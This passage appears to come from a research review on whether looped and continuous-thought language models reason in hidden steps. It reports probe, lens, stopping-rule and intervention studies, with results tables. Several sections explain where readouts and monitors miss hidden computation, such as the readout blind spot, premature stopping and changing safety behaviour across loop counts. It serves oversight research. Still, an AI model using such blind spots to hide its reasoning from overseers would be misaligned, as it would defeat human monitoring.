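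|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 55.2% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 55.6% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 57.8% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 59.4% | 31.4% |

Accuracy on SciQ makes nearly all of its gain in the first eight iterations. Accuracy on MMLU rises above chance only after that, even though MMLU tests a lot of factual knowledge. The type of task therefore only roughly predicts where the gain stops.

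Some published gains from later iterations are probably not real. Huginn's reported score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, rises from 48.7% at 16 iterations to 65.2% at 32. But Geiping and colleagues also write that the model gets close to its peak score on this test after only eight iterations. A different scoring rule for each of the two scores would explain the contradiction.

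The largest gain is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When Huginn writes out its reasoning, it solves none of them with one iteration and 34.8% with 32. But this mostly shows that iterations improve each written step, not how much reasoning the loop does by itself. When Lu and colleagues suppressed the written reasoning, Huginn solved only 4.9% with 32 iterations, compared with 24.9% when it could write.

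The stopping point also depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. On the harder part of ARC, another set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 iterations when the prompt contained no examples. It improved until about 20 iterations with one example, and until 32 with 25 to 50 examples. A developer who tests only short prompts could wrongly conclude that later iterations are useless.

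Almost all of Huginn's improvement late in training depended on repeated iterations. Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, its GSM8K score with written reasoning rose from 9.0% to 34.8% at 32 iterations but stayed at zero with one iteration. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran its core only once, and it scored 1.8% after 180 billion tokens. This comparison shows that the iterations help, but not that they are a good use of compute, because the single-pass version did far less computation.

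### Why large models have used two or four iterations

As *LoopCoder-v2* points out, the delay before each token grows in proportion to the loop count. Training compute grows too, so Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that developers should compare a looped model with an ordinary one that takes as much compute to train. For Ouro, which has 2.6 billion parameters and four loops, that means a model with about 10.4 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro matches ordinary models with 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. On that evidence, Ouro saves memory for weights but doesn't save compute.

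The same rule gives 112 billion parameters for Huginn, which is too high because only its core repeats. Geiping and colleagues estimate that its training compute is close to that of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model.

Gao and colleagues built Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token. Loopie runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, whereas Ouro repeats its whole stack. They chose two loops after comparing models with extra loops to models with the same multiple of stored layers. The benefit of looping was greatest at two loops and fell quickly beyond that. They add that more loops may still make sense where inference compute is cheap.

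After about 600 billion training tokens, Loopie overtook an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters and kept its lead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Gao and colleagues call the two models compute-matched, but they matched the time per training step, and Loopie does about 42% more arithmetic. Loopie stores fewer layers, which frees memory for larger batches and lets the hardware work more efficiently. That helps developers, but the result doesn't contradict Schwethelm and colleagues, who held the amount of arithmetic constant.

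Loopie's success is also weak evidence about hidden serial reasoning, because Loopie is about as deep as the ordinary model. It runs its 27 layers twice, for 54 in sequence, and the ordinary model has 48.

### Looping a mixture of experts more than twice

*Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the two-loop limit to two faults in looped mixtures of experts. Each pass adds its results to the hidden state, so the numbers in the state grow until training becomes unstable. The router, which picks experts for each token, also tends to pick the same ones in every loop, so later loops mostly repeat earlier work. In a plain model with about 100 million parameters, three loops did slightly worse than one, and six made training collapse.

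LOOM, a design by He and colleagues, shrinks each update as the loop count rises and feeds the input back in at every loop. It also uses a separate router for each loop and carries forward a running average of earlier attention results. To compare loop counts at nearly equal compute, He and colleagues used fewer experts per token as they added loops. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

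| Loops | Layers run | Experts per token | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26 | 18.36 | 38.84% |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 17.37 | 39.00% |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 16.58 | 39.53% |
| 5 | 50 | 4 | 16.54 | 39.53% |
| 6 | 60 | 3 | 16.57 | 39.50% |

The fall from 18.36 to 16.54 is about 0.10 nats. Looping improved predictions here, whereas Schwethelm and colleagues found that it made them worse at equal compute. One likely reason is that LOOM keeps all 700 million parameters at every loop count and offsets the compute of extra loops by using fewer parameters at a time. The other changes may also contribute, since He and colleagues give no result for a single-pass model that includes them.

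Without the compute limit, the accuracy of a LOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 42.4% to 47.7% at nine loops, then slipped to 47.5% at 12. This result is harder to interpret because, in these runs, He and colleagues scored the model's predictions after every third loop and, according to their published algorithm, updated the weights each time. A nine-loop model would then get three updates from each batch of text, compared with one for the single-pass model.

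The number of layers run is the most important column for hidden reasoning. Loopie gained hardly any depth over an ordinary model trained with similar compute, while the five-loop LOOM has five times the depth of its single-pass counterpart for about the same compute. If this holds in larger models, compute will no longer be a strong reason to keep loop counts low. But LOOM's accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, on multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science, so there is no evidence yet that it uses the added depth for longer reasoning. Tests that vary the number of dependent steps would be more informative.

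### How to tell whether an iteration still does anything

A flat accuracy curve may mean that later iterations change nothing, or that they change the hidden state in ways the test doesn't detect. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) distinguishes between these cases by measuring every token after every iteration. His main model has a layout like Huginn's but only 57 million parameters, and it was trained with an average of about eight loops.

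The simplest measure is the size of the change in the hidden state, $\lVert s_i - s_{i-1} \rVert$. A second compares the probabilities $p_i$ that the readout gives after iteration $i$ with those after the iteration before:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p_{i-1}) = \sum_v p_i(v) \log \frac{p_i(v)}{p_{i-1}(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. This quantity is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two predictions are identical. Logan counted a token as still changing if its KL divergence was above 0.001.

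| Iteration | Average change in state | Average KL divergence | Tokens still changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.7 | 0.39 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 7.85 | 0.032 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 2.60 | 0.0037 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 1.52 | 0.0014 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.00054 | 10.0% |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.0000085 | 0.1% |

The states approach a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged. By Logan's threshold, nearly three quarters of tokens were still changing at iteration six, and one in ten at iteration eight. Seven is therefore a more accurate figure for when the median token settles than the six he gives.

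The model's loss fell from 3.803 nats with one iteration to 3.217 with four and 3.202 with eight, then stayed level up to 32. About 97% of the improvement came by iteration four, when its predictions for almost every token were still changing. Most of the later changes made little difference to how well the model predicted text.

The measurements support the claim that further iterations would barely change the state, which is narrower than Logan's conclusion that the loss levels off because the model has finished computing. A model can settle on a wrong answer, and training encourages these loops to settle whether or not they have solved the problem. Finding out what the states contain before they settle requires probes.

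Averages can also hide the tokens that matter most for safety. At iteration 16, 0.1% of tokens were still changing, which would be ten tokens in a response of 10,000. Geiping and colleagues found that when Huginn processed a harmful question, its states settled especially slowly on the key words.

### Do learned stopping rules work?

If most tokens settle early, a model can save time by running fewer iterations on them. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn's loop once the KL divergence between successive predictions fell below 0.0005. This rule needed no training and lowered Huginn's score on MTBench, the test of conversational ability, only from 5.63 to 5.56.

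Ouro instead learns when to stop. After each loop $t$, a small gate reads the hidden state and outputs a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop $n$ is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

and the model stops at the first loop where this passes a threshold set by the operator. Suppose the gate outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The total is 0.10 after the first loop, 0.37 after the second and 0.75 after the third, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model stops after three loops.

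Such gates are hard to train. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate learns to favour them, which gives them more of the training signal and makes them better still. Left alone, the gate ends up always choosing the last loop. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its choices. They then freeze the language model and train the gate to continue with probability

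$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

where $I$ is the reduction in loss from the latest loop, with any increase counted as zero, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. They intend $w$ to be close to 0 when looping no longer helps. But with $I = 0$ the formula gives 0.44, so a gate that follows its targets never stops with a probability above 56% at any one loop. Its choices will tend to overstate how long the loop remains useful.

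Logan compared a learned stopping rule with a simple one on his own model. The learned rule used a linear classifier to predict from the hidden state whether the model's top choice would still change. It needed an average of 7.99 iterations per token to match the quality of running eight on every token. The simple rule, which stopped when the KL divergence became small, needed only 4.94.

These numbers overstate the practical gain, because running exactly five iterations on every token was only 0.01 nats worse than running eight. The test also covers only one simple classifier, on a small model that Logan trained once, so it doesn't show that Ouro's more elaborate gate would perform worse than the simple rule.

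For an overseer, the weakness of both kinds of rule is that they depend on the next-token prediction, which could in principle stay the same while a calculation continues in the hidden state. An early stop therefore doesn't prove that no further hidden work was possible. Measuring the change in the hidden state as well would help catch such cases.

### Running a model beyond its trained loop count

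How well a model performs with more iterations depends mainly on how it was trained. Logan trained a very small model on simple children's stories, always with four iterations. Its loss was 1.97 at four iterations, but 6.01 at one and 2.50 at 16. A version trained with varying numbers of iterations did slightly better at four, with a loss of 1.89, and remained stable beyond that, with a loss of 1.88 at both eight and 16.

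A model can remain stable over extra iterations without continuing to improve. Logan's models stopped improving at about the average number of iterations used in their training, which was four for one and eight for the other. He suggests that this may be a general rule and notes that Huginn, with an average of 32, roughly fits it. The evidence is thin because he tested only a few widely spaced iteration counts, and the larger model gained just 0.015 nats between four and eight. He also measured average loss, which could level off while performance on hard problems continued to rise.

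Huginn's best reported GSM8K score, 38.6%, comes from a run with 64 iterations, twice the average used in training. But that run also used weights averaged over many points in training, so the extra iterations may not be what raised the score.

More iterations can affect a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro responded less harmfully to a set of dangerous requests as they added loops, even beyond the four used in training. A safety test at four loops is therefore not a complete measure of how the same weights behave at six.

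Some designs are harder to run for more loops than they were trained with. LOOM has a separate router for each loop and scales its updates according to the total number of loops, so a model trained with nine loops has no router for a tenth. Adding one would mean reusing an old router or training a new one. Huginn doesn't have this problem because every iteration uses the same weights.

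## What do probes find inside the loop of a recurrent-depth model?

Researchers study what a loop computes before it settles by decoding the hidden state after each iteration and looking for the intermediate results of a step-by-step calculation. For example, if the model computes "(2 * 3) + 1" in steps, a 6 should appear before the 7. However, two reasonable decoders can give opposite readings of the same state.

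### The logit lens and the coda lens

The logit lens applies the model's readout to a hidden state from the middle of the network, as if the computation had ended there. If $s_i$ is the state and $W_U$ is the readout's matrix of weights, then

$$z_i = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(s_i)\,W_U$$

RMSNorm is the normalization step, and $z_i$ contains a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The researcher then checks which tokens have the highest logits.

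The logit lens skips Huginn's two coda layers, so Lu and colleagues also used a coda lens, which includes them as the function $C$:

$$z_i = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(C(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(s_i))\big)\,W_U$$

Huginn's core has four layers, R1 to R4. After R4, the coda lens gives the prediction Huginn would have made if the loop had stopped at that iteration. The lens's output after R1, R2 or R3 can't be interpreted this way, because the coda never received those states in training.

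Lu and colleagues compared the lenses on 100 arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers each. They ran 16 iterations and decoded the state at the last position of the prompt, where Huginn has to produce its answer. For one problem, the top five tokens after the last iteration were:

| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
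| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The same pattern held across the 100 problems. With the logit lens, many of the top tokens after R1, R2 and R3 could begin a number, but almost none could after R4. With the coda lens, nearly all of the top tokens after R4 could begin a number, but almost none could after R1 or R2.

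Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 differs because its output feeds both the next iteration and the coda. It may therefore need a format that the readout can't decode directly. The coda recovers the numbers from R4's output, so someone who used only the logit lens there would wrongly conclude that the state contained nothing about arithmetic.

Even the choice of layer may not carry over from one task to another. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applied the logit lens to Huginn on eight chat prompts. Within each iteration, the probability it gave to the actual next token was highest after the last core layer, where Lu and colleagues found gibberish. The two papers used different prompts and measures, but neither explains the discrepancy.

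### Looking for the intermediate result

To test for step-by-step reasoning, Lu and colleagues needed problems where they could distinguish the intermediate result from the answer. Of 2,000 problems, they kept the 67 that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits. They tracked the rank of each digit through the 16 iterations, using the logit lens after R3 and the coda lens after R4, where each lens worked best.

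Both digits rose quickly up the ranking in the early iterations, and on average the final answer ranked higher throughout. If Huginn had first computed the 6 and then used it to get the 7, the 6 should have risen first. In most examples the two digits swapped places at around iteration 6. Lu and colleagues say that Huginn may be using the intermediate result to revise its answer at that point, but they did not investigate further.

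They conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, but that their results don't rule one out. Two features of the test support this caution:

- **It covered only the last position.** Huginn could work out 2 * 3 at an earlier position, as soon as it has read the 3, and the last position could then draw on the result through attention. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) summarizes research on ordinary transformers in which this happens. When a question requires two linked facts, the model often retrieves the first before it reaches the last token.
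- **The comparison token was "the".** Any digit is a more plausible answer to an arithmetic problem than "the", so the rise of the intermediate digit may reflect only that it is a digit. A digit with no role in the problem would have been a better comparison.

The first feature could make the test miss a real intermediate result, and the second could make it report one that isn't there.

On GSM8K, Lu and colleagues tested Huginn at seven loop counts with a prompt that asks for the answer alone:

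| Iterations | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11% |
| 8 | 4.47% |
| 16 | 4.78% |
| 32 | 4.93% |
| 64 | 4.70% |
| 128 | 4.93% |
| 256 | 4.62% |

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so each score at 8 or more iterations corresponds to 59 to 65 correct answers, and these differences are too small to mean anything. With written reasoning, the score at 64 iterations was 24.87%, or 38.13% under a more lenient rule for finding the answer in the text. Lu and colleagues give no scores with written reasoning at other loop counts.

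The accuracy scores are better evidence that Huginn does little multi-step arithmetic in its loop than the lens results are, because they don't depend on where or how the model stores its results. But we can't tell from them whether the model does the arithmetic there on the few problems it gets right.

### Does Huginn change its mind?

Cui and Ye (2026) describe a much more structured process in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. They applied Huginn's coda after each of 30 iterations and tracked the probabilities of the four options in 260 multiple-choice questions. They ran each question with 25 different orders of the options to average out any preference for a particular position.

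At first, the probability was spread about evenly over the options. One option then became the most probable, and in 32% of cases Huginn later switched to another. A switch counted only if each of the two options had been the most probable for at least three iterations in a row. On a question about how to classify starfish, for example, Huginn first gave the highest probability to "fish" and later to "echinoderm".

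Cui and Ye interpret this as a search in which the model explores, commits and corrects itself. Their best evidence comes from varying the answer options. Huginn took 54% more iterations to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. (The paper's abstract says that easy options shorten settling by 54%, but the number in the text implies about 35%.) When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 iterations.

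The evidence for self-correction is weaker. The loop starts from random noise, so an even spread in the first iterations may only mean that the state doesn't yet contain much information about the question. A switch could also happen without any error detection if simple word associations affect the state sooner than more specific knowledge does.

In 72% of switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but the abandoned option always falls into one of their three categories of wrong answer, so chance is 33%. They also report that accuracy was 34% higher when a switch occurred, but only 52% of switches ended on the correct answer, and the questions that produce switches may differ from the others in many ways.

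The readout is sound, since it gives the predictions Huginn would have made with fewer iterations. But it tracks competing final answers, and neither "fish" nor "echinoderm" is an intermediate result that the other depends on. These findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues because Huginn's preferred answer can change during the loop without the loop carrying out a chain of dependent steps.

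### A sudden answer with no visible steps

Small models trained on made-up facts offer a cleaner test, because the researcher knows every step in advance. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) studied a looped model with 30 million parameters, trained using a recipe published by Harsh Kohli and colleagues. The model learned 2,000 facts that link 200 entities through ten relations. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of up to ten relations, and the model must name the entity at the end of the chain without writing the ones in between.

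Lam-Muir applied the model's own readout after every iteration on 340 new questions. Longer chains took more iterations. The correct answer typically ranked first after one iteration for one-link chains and after four iterations for ten-link chains. The intermediate entities never appeared in the readout, at any iteration or chain length.

When the answer did appear, the gap in score between the top two tokens typically changed by 5.8 to 8.0 logits in a single iteration and by 0.2 or less in the others. A change of 6 logits multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 400.

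The correct token must overtake its rivals to take first place, so the overtaking alone is not evidence of anything. Lam-Muir therefore relies on the size of the jump. He compared 274 such moments with 71 steps in which the correct token was about equally close to first place but did not reach it. In 96% of the 274 cases, the jump was larger than in nine tenths of the comparison steps. All 71 comparison steps came from chains of six or more links, so they provide little evidence about short chains. Lam-Muir also checked the pattern only against the published model, which used the same random seed as his own.

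He concludes that the model commits to an answer at the readout and composes it "silently". In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of models from the same recipe do contain recognizable intermediate entities, which overseers could look for. They trained linear classifiers to identify each intermediate entity from the hidden states at all positions in the chain, and the entities became decodable one after another, in the order of the chain.

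The two papers disagree because they use different decoders. Lam-Muir tested whether the model's vocabulary readout ranks an intermediate entity highly, while Massoli and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained to identify the entity could do so. These classifiers could also use positions earlier in the question, and Massoli and colleagues found that each entity is readable at the position of the relation that leads to it.

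*Inside the Loop* (2026) reports a similar sequence in a looped model that follows links given in the prompt. Its probes found all twelve steps of a walk, with the second step clearest at iteration 4 and the twelfth at iteration 16. The first step was out of order, clearest at iteration 7, and in another training run the middle steps were hard to decode.

A loop can therefore work through a chain of dependent steps in order without its own readout revealing them. But these models were trained almost entirely on such chains, so they don't show that a general language model like Huginn does the same.

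### The readout blind spot

Some information in a hidden state cannot affect the readout's output. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, call this the readout blind spot and study one example, the overall size of the state. If every number in a state $H$ doubles, a readout that begins with normalization produces the same probabilities as before, because normalization divides by the size.

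This also means that training can't directly control the size. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss at the current iteration, then $\mathcal{L}(e^t H)$ is the same for every $t$. Its derivative with respect to $t$ is therefore zero, and by the chain rule

$$\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L}(H),\, H \rangle = 0$$

The training signal has no component that would make the state larger or smaller, apart from a very slight effect from the tiny constant used in normalization. But the state's size still affects later iterations. In a common design, each iteration adds an update to the state, and the update depends only on the state's direction. If the state is very large, adding the update barely changes its direction, so later iterations have almost no effect on the prediction.

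Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 and 129 million parameters for four loops, scoring the prediction after every loop. The average size of the final state reached 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger one. A small penalty on size reduced these to 17 and 22. Without the penalty, the smaller model's perplexity on a separate test was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four, so the extra loops did not improve perplexity. With the penalty, it fell from 5.22 after one loop to 5.00 after four.

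They also multiplied the final state of a published 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the model's loss hardly changed. This confirms that the readout ignores the state's size in a larger model. Ouro doesn't necessarily have the same training problem, because it normalizes its state between loops.

None of this is evidence of hidden reasoning. When Sharma and Vu reset the state's size after the first loop, the loss rose by at most 0.0055 nats, so the growth carried almost no useful information. Normalization also completely hides only one number per token. The practical risk for overseers is mistaking a change in size for continuing computation. Lam-Muir had to withdraw a claim for this reason. In his model, the state kept moving after the answer appeared, but about 96% of that movement (measured by squared length) only changed the state's size.

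Most other information isn't strictly invisible, but the readout may still be a poor way to find it. In another experiment, Massoli and colleagues trained looped models to memorize made-up biographies. They decoded the states with the models' own readout and with a tuned lens, which adds a learned linear adjustment before the readout:

$$z^{(t)} = \mathrm{readout}(W_t h^{(t)} + b_t)$$

Here $h^{(t)}$ is the state after loop $t$, and $W_t$ and $b_t$ are fitted separately for each loop. The score is the number of bits gained over a uniform guess among the possible answers. It ended at about 8.9. After the first loop, the models' own readout scored between −94 and −1.2 in eight configurations, so it was often confidently wrong. The tuned lens scored between −0.6 and 5.3 on the same states.

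A trained decoder might learn the facts itself, in which case its success wouldn't show that the model holds them. Massoli and colleagues ruled this out by training the decoder on some of the people and testing it on others. It worked for other people whose biographies the model had memorized, but did worse than guessing for people the model had never seen.

Training also affects when a fact becomes readable. Massoli and colleagues retrained all eight configurations to predict the answer after every loop, with a separate normalization for each loop. Nearly all of the information was then readable after the first loop. So even if a fact becomes readable only after several loops, the task may not have needed that many.

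### Why probes after convergence say little

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, show that some measurements can't reveal how a loop reached its answer, however good the decoder is. Let $G$ be one iteration on a given input, and suppose the state reaches a fixed point $h^*$, which means that

$$G(h^*) = h^*$$

Skipping any later iterations therefore leaves the answer unchanged. Those iterations will also match perfectly when compared, because each applies the same function to the same state. This is true whether the model reached $h^*$ through ten dependent steps or a single guess.

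Suppose two models both output 34 for "(9 + 8) * 2" and reach a fixed point by iteration 8. One worked out 17 first, and the other recognized the problem from training. Removing iteration 12 changes neither answer, but this doesn't show whether either model reasons step by step, because any steps took place before iteration 8. Real loops usually only come close to a fixed point. Zhang and colleagues prove that removing a late iteration then has only a small effect, as long as the loop tends to shrink small disturbances.

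They tested this on 64 small looped models, trained on two tasks:

- reporting at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even
- adding one to a binary number

The models differed in their random seed, how they received the input, how they represented positions, and how their loop counts were set. All 64 were perfect on inputs of the lengths used in training. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1, so only some had learned a general method. Even among models that differed only in their random seed, accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0.10 to 0.95.

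The usual measurements did not distinguish them. In all 50 models that solved enough problems to test, skipping an iteration changed none of the correct answers. Measures of similarity between successive iterations had correlations of at most 0.32, in either direction, with accuracy on longer inputs.

Zhang and colleagues propose looking at the start of the loop instead. For each position in the input, they record the first iteration after which the decoded output no longer changes. If this iteration number grows in proportion to input length, the model may be working through the input in order, but if it stays constant, the model is probably using a shortcut. On tasks with long series of rearrangements, successful models solved a fixed number of additional positions per iteration.

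They checked two of these models by replacing the state at one position partway through the loop. This damaged only the answers at later positions that the model had not yet solved. In three further groups of 16 models, the best early measurements had correlations of 0.58 to 0.90 with accuracy on longer inputs. Late measurements were sometimes useful too. In one group, the similarity between successive states separated models that were still computing from models that had failed to learn the task.

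All of these models have at most 25 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues make no claims about Huginn or Ouro. But their argument about fixed points applies to any loop that settles. It would undermine a study that sampled only the last few iterations, but not the results of Lu and colleagues or Cui and Ye, who decoded Huginn from the first iteration.

### What a probe result licenses

A positive result shows that a particular decoder can recover the information from a state. If the decoder is the model's own readout, the model very likely computed the information itself. A trained probe needs more checks, because it might do some of the computation. For example, if a state encodes a 2, a 3 and a multiplication sign, the probe might combine them into a 6 that the model never computed. Researchers test how well the same kind of probe learns arbitrary labels, and whether the original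 probe works on new examples.

A negative result applies only to the decoder, positions and iterations tested. Wang and Reid add that a failure may not mean the information is absent. The model may be unable to do the task, or the method may extract only part of the information. Their Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in one state would affect a later one, can't detect information that the model holds but isn't currently using.

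Only a causal intervention can show that the model uses what a probe finds. Massoli and colleagues carried one out on chains of ten links. They took two questions that started from different entities but ended with the same relations, and copied part of the hidden state from one to the other at a single position. They replaced only the directions that their probe used to identify entities:

$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

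Here $P$ keeps only those directions. If the model uses the entity, it should continue from the new one and reach a different answer, which the researchers can work out in advance. For changes made after iterations 2 to 5, the model gave that answer in at least 79% of cases. Replacing the same number of random directions produced it 67 to 82 percentage points less often. The evidence is weaker after iteration 1, because the random replacement also produced the new answer in 51% of cases.

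They also copied states from questions that had reached the same entity by a different route. The model still gave its original answer in more than 99% of cases, so the copied part seems to represent the entity and little else about the question. Together, the probe and replacement results are strong evidence that this small model reasons in hidden steps.

The closest experiment on Huginn mostly failed. Wang and Reid tried to swap the intermediate concept in questions that require two linked facts, and the answer changed as predicted in 5 of 90 trials. But Huginn answered only 28% of these questions correctly without the edits. The edits also skipped the earliest part of the loop, even though Wang and Reid could read the answer to one such question by iteration 2 or 3.

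Another of Wang and Reid's experiments helps explain why such edits may not last. Huginn receives the input again at every iteration of its loop. When they replaced this input with that of a similar prompt after 12 of 16 iterations, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer every time. The model seems to continually recompute its state from the input, retaining information from earlier states for only about two iterations. A single edit to the state could therefore disappear even if the model normally uses the edited information.

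A better test on Huginn would start with arithmetic problems that it answers correctly, such as "(2 * 3) + 1". The researcher would take the state just after the brackets in "(2 + 2) + 1", insert it early in the loop at the same position in the first problem, and keep it there for the remaining iterations. If Huginn relies on the intermediate result, its answer should change from 7 to 5. A state from "(5 + 1) + 1" should leave the answer at 7, because the brackets again give 6.

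## Do continuous thoughts carry out the reasoning credited to them?

Coconut and CODI are easier to test than Huginn because each latent thought has its own position in the sequence. A researcher can delete a thought, overwrite it or replace it with one from another problem, and check whether the answer changes.

The claim to test is that each thought holds an intermediate result that the model needs, much as a written step would. Hao and colleagues credited Coconut's success on logic puzzles to a search along several routes at once, and Shen and colleagues found intermediate results in CODI's thoughts. Three other explanations could fit the same observations:

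- The thoughts provide extra computing room. The layers have more positions at which to do parallel work, and the input at those positions hardly matters.
- The model learned a shortcut in training. It answers straight from the question and ignores its thoughts.
- The thoughts are only a record of the answer, which the model worked out while processing the question.

### Deleting the thoughts

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and the newer Llama-3.2-1B. They used GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. In a ProsQA puzzle, the model is given made-up facts such as "Every bompus is a wumpus" and must choose which of two categories Tom belongs to. The solution takes three to six steps.

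They then inserted the marker early that ends latent mode, so the model had to answer after zero to five thoughts. On both sets of puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it. On GSM8K, all the models needed at least some of their thoughts.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a useful control in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Their placeholder model went through the same staged training as Coconut, but it received six fixed, learned tokens in place of its own hidden states. It therefore had the extra computation without having its hidden states fed back as input.

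| Base model | Method | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-2 small | CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-2 small | Placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 99.8% | 99.8% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
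| Llama-3.2-1B | Placeholders | 99.8% | 99.8% | 26.8% | 3.9% |

On ProsQA, none of these models needs its continuous thoughts. The placeholder version of GPT-2 scored higher than the version that wrote out its reasoning (79.0%), so Coconut's high score is not evidence of a hidden search. The staged training seems to teach the model to answer from the question alone.

Deleting the thoughts does lower accuracy on GSM8K, but it also lowers the accuracy of the placeholder models. The Llama placeholder model lost 22.9 points, although its six tokens are the same for every problem and carry no information about the one being solved. A large drop could therefore reflect the loss of extra computation. Coconut's lead over the placeholder model, 9.3 points for GPT-2 and 6.4 for Llama, is a better estimate of what feedback adds.

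Aswal and colleagues trained a version of Coconut on a shuffled curriculum, in which examples from other stages kept reappearing. On GPT-2, this version solved 39.1% of GSM8K without its continuous thoughts and only 30.8% with them. It may have gone back to writing out its steps, since the earliest stage consists of fully written solutions, and 39.1% is close to the 41.9% solved by the model that always writes them out.

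### Does the feedback help, or did the training?

A model that has always had six thoughts may do badly without them simply because it was never trained to answer that way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained each model to answer directly, with latent thoughts, or with written reasoning, using the same data for all three modes. On the logic puzzles, scores with latent thoughts and with direct answers differed by at most 0.4 points. On GSM8K, latent thoughts scored higher than direct answers by 5.9 points for CODI on GPT-2 and 0.9 for Coconut on Llama, but lower by 0.3 for Coconut on GPT-2 and 2.4 for CODI on Llama.

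GPT-2 models trained separately reproduced the gap on GSM8K that Hao and colleagues had reported, with 33.1% for Coconut and 16.8% for the direct-answer model. Training on worked solutions, which the direct-answer model never saw, may not explain the whole lead, because learning three modes at once may also have weakened the latent mode in the combined model. Written reasoning beat Coconut's thoughts by 19.2 points in the combined GPT-2 model. If written reasoning scored about 42% there, as it did when trained alone, the thoughts scored only about 22%, compared with 33.1% when Coconut was trained separately. Training is a much safer explanation for the logic puzzle results, because the early-stopping test also supports it.

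Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, made a smaller change, setting one thought at a time to zero and letting the model compute the later ones as usual. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, which has everyday multiple-choice questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect depended on which thought they zeroed and was often largest for those in the middle of the sequence. Coconut's answers changed more often than CODI's, and answers changed less with stronger base models.

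These results show that some thoughts affect some answers. But some of those answers may have changed because the model was never trained on a vector of zeros, rather than because a reasoning step was removed.

### Swapping thoughts between problems

Replacing a thought with one from another problem is a stricter test. The model can still do the extra computation and receives a familiar kind of input, but any intermediate result in the replacement is for the wrong problem.

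In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by swapping either the written reasoning or Coconut's five latent thoughts between exam questions from MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after swap | Accuracy with Coconut, before and after swap | Answers changed (written / Coconut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
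| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

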